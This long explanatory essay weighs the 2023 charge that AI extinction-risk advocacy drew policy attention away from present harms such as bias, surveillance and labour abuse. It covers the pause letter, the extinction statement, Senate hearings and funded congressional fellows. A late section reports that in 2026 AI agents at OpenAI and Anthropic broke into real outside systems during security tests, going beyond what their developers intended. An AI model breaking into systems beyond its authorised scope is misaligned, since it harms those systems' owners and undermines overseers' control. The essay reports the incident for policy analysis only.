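# The charge that extinction-risk advocacy diverted AI policy from present harms in 2023

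## The dispute of 2023 and the people in it

The diversion charge is that advocacy about human extinction from artificial intelligence, above all in 2023, reduced the attention lawmakers gave to harms AI was already causing. Researchers who study bias, labor abuse and surveillance in AI systems made the charge, mostly against well-funded nonprofits and the scientists who signed their open letters. Because the charge is about cause, it depends on a counterfactual nobody could observe, namely how much attention the existing harms would have had without the extinction warnings.

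Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, worker surveillance, wrongful arrests, fraud and loss of privacy. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers instead say "existential risk", which also covers permanent collapse or disempowerment. Catastrophic risk is broader than either and includes AI-aided biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, whether or not everyone dies.

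### Two groups, and the people who fit neither

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell are probably the best known of the present-harms critics. Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Mitchell works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. With Angelina McMillan-Major they wrote a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Google fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people, according to Fast Company, and later forced out Mitchell. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wanted the conversation to include, among others, immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic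 stress from filtering the output of generative systems, and artists whose work companies had taken. Civil-society groups working on privacy and civil rights are also on this side.

Safety groups are the nonprofits, funders and researchers whose policy work centres on catastrophic risk. Two of them set off most of the events of 2023. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, has staff in the United States and Europe, and tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, does research, advocacy and what it calls field-building. Safety groups typically worry that developers will build a system more capable than people, fail to give it the goals they intended, and then be unable to stop it.

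In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the stereotypes of the AI safety and AI ethics sides in order to challenge them. They think one real difference near the root of the dispute is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People on the safety side generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people on the ethics side think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the rest follows from that disagreement, including how urgent the matter is, who should get the money, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two sides also differ in values. The safety research agenda leans toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda toward protecting those who carry the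 heaviest burdens now.

The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. According to Bristow and colleagues, both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. This makes it hard to say which side won, since a rule that forces companies to submit to outside audits could serve either cause.

Many people fit neither description, or both. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the field's highest prize, the Turing Award, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed the year's two best-known warnings about advanced AI. He had also spent years voicing concern about biased data sets, automated weapons and lost jobs, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), and his "main concern" in May 2023 was misuse for cyber attacks, disinformation and the undermining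 of democracies. In the same report, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a company that sells language models, made the diversion charge, calling talk of an extinction-level event "harmful to those real pragmatic policy efforts". According to Bristow and colleagues, a two-way split also leaves out open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people who want AI to go faster.

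Even the labels used in the dispute are loaded. Calling discrimination a "near-term" issue can imply that the people who work on it are short-sighted, and reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it flags.

### Where federal policy stood when ChatGPT appeared

On 4 October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It was the fullest statement the Biden administration had made of what it thought the problem with AI was. The Blueprint set out five protections. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have control over data about them, should know when an automated system is making a decision that affects them and why, and should be able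 to opt out and reach a human being where appropriate. The Blueprint covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however simple the technology.

In the Blueprint's examples, employers had used automated tools to watch workers, in some cases restricting their ability to organize. Other tools had falsely accused students of cheating, denied health benefits to older people and led to the arrest of innocent people. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022) paired the Blueprint with a long list of agency work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department had published guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender who turns someone down must give specific reasons, even if an opaque model made the decision. The Federal Trade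 Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance, and the health department had proposed a rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms.

Nothing in the five protections or on that list concerns extinction or loss of control. An administration's account of its own achievements is not a neutral sample of federal AI policy, but it does show which harms officials had in mind before the public argument began, mainly discrimination and violations of privacy.

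Many entries on the list are promises that an agency "will release" guidance, or notes that it "is exploring" rules. The Blueprint itself opens with a legal disclaimer that it is a "non-binding" white paper and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". So in late 2022 the present-harms agenda had the attention of the White House and a good deal of text behind it, but very little new law.

### Attention, text and law

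A policy agenda is the set of problems that officials give serious attention to at a given time. Three instruments of American government provide some evidence of it, and they serve quite different functions.

At a hearing, a congressional committee questions witnesses, usually in public. AIP's *Schumer Outlines Framework for AI Legislation* describes hearings as the traditional way to shape and justify legislation. They generate testimony and press coverage but don't change anyone's legal obligations. A bill is a draft law that a member of Congress introduces. It has no force until both chambers pass it and the President signs it (or Congress overrides a veto), and most bills die in committee. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It binds the agencies at once, but it can reach private companies only through powers that existing law gives the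 government, and the next President can cancel it without Congress.

Hearings, then, mostly measure attention, and bills and white papers measure what officials have put in writing. Both can increase without any change in binding law. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Congress still passed no comprehensive AI law, and they name the lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, of which 14 became law.

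The diversion charge can therefore be true on one measure and false on another. Committee time is limited, so senators who spend an hour on runaway AI cannot spend it on tenant screening. Text is less limited, because one bill or order can address both. Diversion is harder to show in enacted law, because there was so little of it to begin with. Extinction advocacy would have done damage there only if it prevented a privacy or discrimination statute from passing, and showing that requires knowing why such statutes were already failing.

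### From the pause letter to the autumn

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published later that month, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

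Sources disagree about the day the open letter was published. The institute's page is dated 22 March, and in September the institute counted its six months from that date. Gebru and colleagues put publication on Tuesday 28 March. Press coverage fits the later date, since Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the letter as news early on the 29th. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that someone shared the embargoed text on social media too soon, which plausibly reconciles the two dates. Most likely, the document was dated 22 March and the public first saw it on 28 March. The later date is the relevant one for judging what moved lawmakers.

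The letter does not use the word "extinction". In it, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". It proposed fairly conventional government measures: a dedicated regulator, tracking of very large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Within days it published answers to common questions, naming discrimination, misinformation and effects on labor as harms that "merit work to solve". It also said there that it had supported the EU's AI Act and federal efforts against misleading AI claims. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper is the first entry in the letter's list of references, but the paper's four listed authors still objected, replying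 on 31 March that the letter steered discussion toward imaginary risks and away from real ones.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Hinton, the next prominent voice, thought development should continue. In a New York Times interview published on 1 May and summarized by Fortune (2023), he said he was leaving Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people, but that he expected more benefit than risk in the shorter term and that a pause in America would only give China a lead. Two days after the interview, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us".

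Hinton's departure made the dispute personal. In the Associated Press report, Mitchell was upset that he had not spoken out while he held a position of power at Google, especially after the company got rid of Gebru. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". On CNN, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meanwhile, the White House had summoned the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris on 4 May. Officials described the meeting as covering both near-term and long-term risks.

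On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter had avoided the word "extinction". MeriTalk reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the systems in question. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement contains no policy proposal. The center wanted it to make the subject easier to raise, and to let experts who took the risk seriously see how many others did. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but the statement itself does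 not mention that harm.

Three weeks later, on 21 June, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer laid out a plan for AI legislation called the SAFE Innovation Framework, for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic ones) and explainability, with innovation as its "north star". In the speech, which the Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he spoke of racial bias in hiring, exploited workers, companies that track children, faked election footage, and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". Of the ten topics he proposed for expert sessions in the autumn, one was "guarding against doomsday scenarios", another was workforce, and a third was privacy and liability. Schumer said the plan followed months of talks with more than 100 developers, scientists, workforce experts and advocates,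 so at least some of the work came before the extinction statement.

The nine sessions, which he named AI Insight Forums, began on 13 September. On 21 September the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). It credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, congressional hearings on large-scale risks, and emergency meetings at the White House. This gave critics a clear admission of influence, but advocacy groups often make such claims about their own campaigns. According to Hatz and colleagues, many analysts trace the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT, which had been out for four months when the letter appeared.

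On 25 October the institute joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in an open letter proposing three American policies to address present harms and emerging threats together. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI that his successor revoked in January 2025. The British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

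## What the critics charge and how diversion would work

Critics had been making the diversion charge in public for seven months when the Bletchley summit opened. The first full version was Gebru and colleagues' reply to the pause letter. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed similar measures in 2021. But they argued that the letter discussed "powerful digital minds" while addressing none of three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and large-scale taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, a moral view that puts great weight on the far future, and called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm deployed systems do.

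Part of their argument is that people who come to think of a chatbot as a mind that could one day turn on us may trust its output too much and hold the machine responsible for what its makers did. Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and be accountable for what their products generate. They named no bill or hearing that the letter had displaced, which would have been difficult only three days after the letter came out.

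### From public debate to lawmakers' time

Over the following months, other critics applied the charge to regulation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in a June interview excerpted by The Living Library that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" for existential risk from AI, and added that "ghost stories are contagious". Elsewhere that month, she said such a story was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needed to solve. In an interview with the news site Context, she favored privacy laws and labor organizing as an alternative, and warned that the technology industry had too much influence over current efforts to regulate AI.

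Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more practical complaint in the same month, saying that the science-fiction narrative distracts people from tractable problems they could start working on today. In September she attended the first AI Insight Forum. Tate Ryan-Mosley, who interviewed her afterwards for MIT Technology Review, noted that the guest list was weighted heavily toward executives and that early coverage devoted a lot of space to Elon Musk's worry about "civilizational risks".

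The journal *Nature* made the charge in a June 2023 editorial. Its editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", they wrote. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes this passage to dispute it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two complaints in the editorial. One is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

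Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the version of the charge that comes closest to a claim about Congress. She wrote in an October 2023 book excerpt that minimizing existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In the same excerpt, which AIPressRoom reposted as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she still supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and suggested that companies that fear their tools might end humanity could choose not to release them. Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, made the argument to the Senate in a written statement for Schumer's forums. She granted that a doomsday scenario is a risk, but said it should not distract Congress from writing controls on the harms Americans suffer now.

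The charge has since changed somewhat. In 2023 Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that AI laboratories' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They expanded the case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. That year Karen Hao also published *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI that likens the large AI companies to colonial empires living off other people's data and labor. Critics now often target the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the people selling AGI and the people warning about it as joint supporters of the same vision of all-powerful machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restates the charge along these lines, citing Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, and identifies the concentration of economic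 and computing power as what officials are overlooking.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a specific mechanism by which diversion would work.

The group argues that once officials assume AGI is coming, they stop treating it as an outcome they could promote or avoid, and the assumption constrains every other choice they make. This form of the charge is harder to test than the 2023 one, because an assumption can shape a policy without anyone mentioning extinction.

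### Four claims inside one charge

The critics' statements contain at least four claims, and each would leave a different trace.

The simplest version of the charge is that officials spent less time on present harms than they otherwise would have. Buolamwini's phrase about legislative attention and Haven's plea to Congress both express it. If it is true, the record from the spring of 2023 onward should show work on bias, surveillance or privacy slowing or stopping. The best evidence would be a hearing that a committee dropped, a section that drafters cut, or a staff member's statement that the office had to choose. A rise in talk about extinction would not be enough, since it could have happened without reducing other work.

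Another claim, about remedies, is that a legislature can give AI plenty of time and still write the wrong rules. Licensing, a rule that a company must get government permission before it builds or releases certain AI models, makes sense if the danger lies in a few very capable future systems. It does little for someone whom a simple screening program has turned down for a job or an apartment. It may also favor large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more revenue. If this claim is true, we would expect the bills of 2023 to base their requirements on a model's size or capability, and large developers to be friendlier to them than small ones. A licensing plan might set requirements this way, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one that September. But licensing rules are a diversion only if they replaced other rules, so a bill that also restricts discriminatory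 software would not count.

Some critics also argue that focusing on distant risks helps companies avoid accountability for their current products. In Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Jenna Burrell noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that European regulation might force his company to leave Europe. In Burrell's account, the European rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which are harder for a company to face than a speculative future. Sarah Myers West of AI Now made the same point in *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause*, saying that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". If they are right, we would expect companies to have welcomed rules for future systems while lobbying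 against rules for current products.

Altman's behavior fits that prediction, but some of his competitors' behavior doesn't. Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, both made the diversion charge. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Clegg said that current problems deserve full attention. An executive whose company would rather not face rules on advanced models has an obvious reason to call catastrophic risk a distraction. Commercial motives therefore existed on both sides, and a motive alone doesn't show that lawmakers were misled.

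The last claim is about money and talent. Okezue Bell, in another statement for the Senate forums, criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has become a large source of support for AI safety work. He argued that its wealthy adherents' focus on long-term risk "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". This complaint centered on Open Philanthropy, a funder that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized Politico's reporting on those fellows and called the operation a reminder of how exposed government is to special interests.

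If safety groups drew money away from present-harms groups, we would expect foundations that had funded civil-rights work on AI to have cut their grants or let them grow more slowly, and researchers to have changed fields. It's quite possible that none of this happened and that present-harms groups still lost ground because they were outspent. A donor who would never have funded research on biased software takes no money from it by funding safety groups, but those groups can then afford more staff and more meetings.

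### Why attention might be scarce

Most of the 2023 statements assert diversion without explaining how it happens. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, tries to explain it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are professors in Montreal. The four objected to the Center for AI Safety's phrase "global priority". They argued that a priority necessarily takes attention and resources from something else, because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible and has happened before, but on which governments spend rather little because it is unlikely and other problems are pressing.

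Richards and colleagues argued that not every AI risk can be a priority, because attention and money are both finite. People also take cues from one another about what to look at, they wrote, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject. Similarly, a writer for Undark argued that we can deal with everything in theory, but that in practice "money and attention are finite".

They also explained how measures against extinction risk could get in the way of work on other problems. Limiting the open release of models might make sense if the fear is that a system will escape onto the internet, but it could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. A questionnaire about how a project might contribute to extinction could keep researchers from asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. They conceded that some rules serve both purposes, such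 as one keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

The weakest step is probably their claim of an asymmetry. They wrote that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but "the converse is not true". Limited attention doesn't establish this, because time spent on facial recognition also takes time away from runaway AI. They would also have to show that work on present harms lowers the risk of extinction, while work on extinction does little for present harms. They support the first half by arguing that a rogue superintelligence would have to get past many checkpoints, including a fully automated economy and access to weapons, and that people would be dealing with tangible problems at each one. But they undercut the second half by granting that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behavior in AI systems, will probably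 bring immediate benefits.

Political scientists have studied scarce attention for decades. *The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, describes a government that can handle many issues at once as long as it delegates them to committees and agencies, which work in parallel and mostly out of public view. Issues that need the President, the Senate leadership or floor time have to wait, because the people at the top can deal with only a few things at a time. Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) proposes a stricter, zero-sum form of crowding out, in which one issue rises on the public agenda only at the expense of others.

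Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has said that Congress tends to legislate on a technology only once. If so, leaving present harms out of the first big AI bill would be a much greater loss than leaving them out of a subcommittee hearing.

This work suggests looking for diversion in 2023 near the top of the system. Subcommittees could hold hearings on hiring software and on runaway AI in the same month, but Schumer's time and space in whatever bill he chose to back were scarcer. None of these theories predicts which issue will lose attention, however. Twenty extra hearings on AI may displace hearings on something unrelated. AI issues are likely rivals because they share committees and staff, but this also means that what staff learn about one issue helps them with the next.

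### The view that alarm helps every cause

Those who reject the charge think that alarm about a technology draws attention to all of its problems. On this view, a senator who hears that AI might kill everyone asks for a briefing, which also covers discrimination. Richards and colleagues themselves conceded that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety, although they worried that it might backfire.

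Price and Connelly objected to Nature's editorial partly because it seemed to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Both have led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. A critic can accept that people can hold both worries and still point out that a committee with limited time has to choose a subject. Price and Connelly's stronger argument is that the risks are connected. If algorithms built to keep people on their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, they wrote, that makes every other threat harder to deal with. And some near-term dangers, such as language models that help people build weapons, become visible only to those who follow the latest systems. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly took the extinction warning seriously and still wanted people to talk about present harms.

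An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi gives some support to this view. They found that headlines about existential risk did not make members of the public less worried about immediate harms. However, people reading headlines do not have to divide limited working time between issues, as policymakers do.

The enlarging effect also depends on people drawn in by one harm being willing to work with people who care about another, and in AI they often were not. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a November 2022 talk, months before the pause letter, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson had recently started working on safety at OpenAI.

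### Share, count and counterfactual

Competition for limited attention can occur even as total attention grows, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that Congress held 10 hearings on AI in one year and 30 in the next, and that the share dealing with present harms fell from 90% to 60%. The number of hearings on present harms would still have doubled, from 9 to 18.

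A critic who cites the share and a safety group that cites the count are both correct. Which figure matters more depends on whether the issues are competing for a single law. If Congress will pass one AI law and then move on, as Venkatasubramanian's point implies, the share is the better guide. If Congress can pass several laws, or if agencies do most of the regulating, the count is the better guide, because 18 hearings are better than 9 regardless of what else was on the schedule.

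Neither figure shows what Congress would have done without the warnings, since ChatGPT would have prompted some hearings anyway. The table keeps the outcome fixed at 18 hearings on present harms and varies only the guess about what would have happened without the warnings. It assumes throughout that 90% of all AI hearings are on present harms.

| Without the extinction warnings, Congress would have held | Hearings on present harms in that case | Effect of the warnings |
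|---|---|---|
| 10 AI hearings | 9 | 9 more |
| 20 AI hearings | 18 | none |
| 30 AI hearings | 27 | 9 fewer |

The number of hearings on present harms could have doubled even if extinction warnings seriously diverted attention from those harms, and their share of all hearings could have fallen even if the warnings helped. Nobody can observe how many such hearings would have been held without the warnings. Researchers can narrow the range by checking how fast hearings were increasing before March 2023, by comparing committees that safety groups lobbied with ones they didn't, or by asking the people who set the schedule. They also have to decide what counts as a hearing on present harms, since a three-hour session may include ten minutes on discrimination.

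### The argument premise by premise

To examine the charge, Swoboda and colleagues set it out as a formal argument, which they call the Distraction Argument. They built it from popular sources, including the Nature editorial and reporting on Gebru's remarks at a 2023 conference. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and the paper gives this affiliation on its first page. The institute's stake in the answer is a reason to check the reasoning closely, but not to dismiss it.

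The argument runs as follows:

1. Discourse about existential risk has four effects: (a) more hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominating policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves; (c) companies framing public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders focusing their legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
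3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would detract from work on current harms.

They are most convincing on investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of doom, and it probably caused much of the worry as well. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Critics can concede this point without much weakening the diversion charge, because hype matters to that charge only if it changes what officials do.

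Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement alongside executives, and that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies played risks down. The comparison with other industries is a good reason to doubt that extinction talk gave AI executives their access. But a list of signatories is poor evidence of who gets to meet policymakers, and Ryan-Mosley's description of the first Senate forum suggests that executives got a great many of the seats. The tobacco comparison also doesn't explain why AI executives would sign a statement that their products might end the human race. And because Swoboda and colleagues tie the effect to self-regulation, they miss the critics' worry about licensing, where a company asks for government rules that suit it.

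Swoboda and colleagues offer thinner evidence that companies don't steer discussion toward the future. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and inaccurate output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and whistleblowers who alleged in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company can silence its employees and still prefer that senators discuss the distant future. Both examples also come from the year after the events in dispute. Altman's remarks about leaving Europe, which Burrell had cited in 2023, are more relevant. Swoboda and colleagues' stronger argument is that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it.

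They cite California as their example from legislation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples contradict any claim that politicians forgot about present harms, but as evidence about counts they have the same limitation as the 18 hearings. One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialized models, which is close to what present-harms critics had been saying about remedies. The veto may partly reflect the success of the critics' objection, and it is little help in judging how much of the session the bill had used up.

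Swoboda and colleagues dispute premise 2, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about existential risk may amplify concern about other risks. Interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, judging by search trends and continued funding. Yet they allow that there could be "some" distraction, even if it is not significant, because the two views of risk may recommend different work. For instance, someone worried about present harms might remove biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". Given that concession, though, a critic who thinks the distraction was modest but came at a bad moment can accept almost everything they write.

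More generally, premise 1 of the reconstruction joins four effects, so it fails if any one of them does, whereas a critic may need only one. If licensing plans pushed a privacy bill off the Senate's schedule, the charge would be true even if hype, executives and corporate framing had nothing to do with it. The premises also omit the argument from finite attention that Richards and colleagues made in their essay. Swoboda and colleagues cite the essay under a different argument, about whether people would have chances to stop a superintelligence. They do show that popular versions of the charge assume causes nobody had demonstrated, but the charge could still be true.

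### Whether the risks are still hypothetical

Many of the 2023 statements assume that catastrophic risk is imaginary. Haven wrote that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI offered "no equivalent real world evidence" of an existential threat, and Whittaker's remark about 1950 rests on the same assumption. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Agents have now gone beyond what their developers intended, so loss of control in general is no longer "purely hypothetical". The step from there to human extinction is still a long one, and people disagree about it as much as they did before.

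Not every critic relied on that premise. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Someone who holds that view could blame the break-ins on careless companies and want the same accountability rules as before. The break-ins also blur the line between present harms and future risks, since they are present harms whatever they suggest about later systems.

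The evidence of 2026 about whether the danger is real cannot settle whether diversion took place in 2023. A real danger can still push another real problem off a committee's schedule. If extinction warnings did keep the country from passing a privacy law, the 2026 evidence might persuade some people that the tradeoff was worthwhile, but the law would still be missing. If the warnings took no attention away from present harms, that would remain true even if every forecast of catastrophe turned out to be wrong.

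## Reporting on money, fellows and access in Washington

On 13 October 2023, midway through Schumer's forums, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife finance, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In a passage that Lazzaro quoted in Fortune, Bordelon called the fellows "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. He wrote that critics feared this would divert Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies.

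### Where the fellows worked

Schumer relied on three senators for his AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had just proposed licensing with Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come directly from a job at OpenAI. According to Lazzaro, other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both of which helped develop AI rules.

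Fellows in these positions were well placed to influence the agenda. If attention is scarcest near the Senate leadership, a few people working alongside Schumer's lieutenants could matter more than a larger number in the agencies. Fellows also do more than advise. When Open Philanthropy advertised the program in 2021, it told applicants for congressional places that they would draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions.

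Most congressional offices have no full-time AI staffer of their own. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found that even in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In a typical office, a staffer handles AI along with several other subjects, and most of the technical knowledge comes from committee staff. Someone who arrives already knowing the subject is therefore very useful to an office and probably influential in it.

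Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding this influence "covertly", but the funder had advertised the fellowship openly and published the names of all 15 members of the 2022 cohort with their hosts, including Heinrich's office. The arrangement was also legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. Still, someone who met a senator's AI adviser may well not have known who paid the adviser's salary.

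The list makes the first cohort look less like an operation aimed at Congress. Two of the 15 fellows worked in Congress, one for Heinrich and one for a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and three worked in federal agencies. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties. The fellowship also covered biosecurity, and one fellow helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask program. By October 2023, though, fellows were working for at least four senators and two committees.

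### Whether anyone screened them for their views

By then the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Remco Zwetsloot cofounded, was running the program. It trains fellows part time for about ten weeks, helps them find a host, and pays them while they work there for a year or two. Most receive a base salary of $105,000.

Zwetsloot answered the diversion charge in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He also said that Horizon turns down money from prospective donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. On fellows who came from AI companies, he said that some former employees are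 quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, also denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in the right-wing magazine The New American, quotes him as saying that Horizon's staff started the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own legal entity.

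That description overstates the separation for the first cohort. The program carried Open Philanthropy's name, and the foundation collected the applications, shared them with outside advisers, and expected to pay some of the fellows itself. The claim of independence is more believable for 2023, when Horizon was a separate organization, although Moskovitz's money still funded much of its work.

The 2021 advertisement is also relevant to the dispute over screening. Open Philanthropy wanted people who cared or knew about the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and similar technologies, and it asked each applicant for a statement of motivation. Horizon has since said that it does not screen prospective fellows for ideological alignment. Both accounts can be true, because a selection panel can look for interest in a subject without asking what applicants think of licensing, and "long-term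 societal impacts" could include lost jobs.

But the diversion charge is about which problems officials attend to, so choosing people by the subject they care about matters more than choosing them by their opinions. A fellow who mostly thinks about engineered pandemics can change what a senator hears about, even with no view on licensing. Horizon's rule about donors doesn't address this, since a donor can care about a subject without asking for any particular bill.

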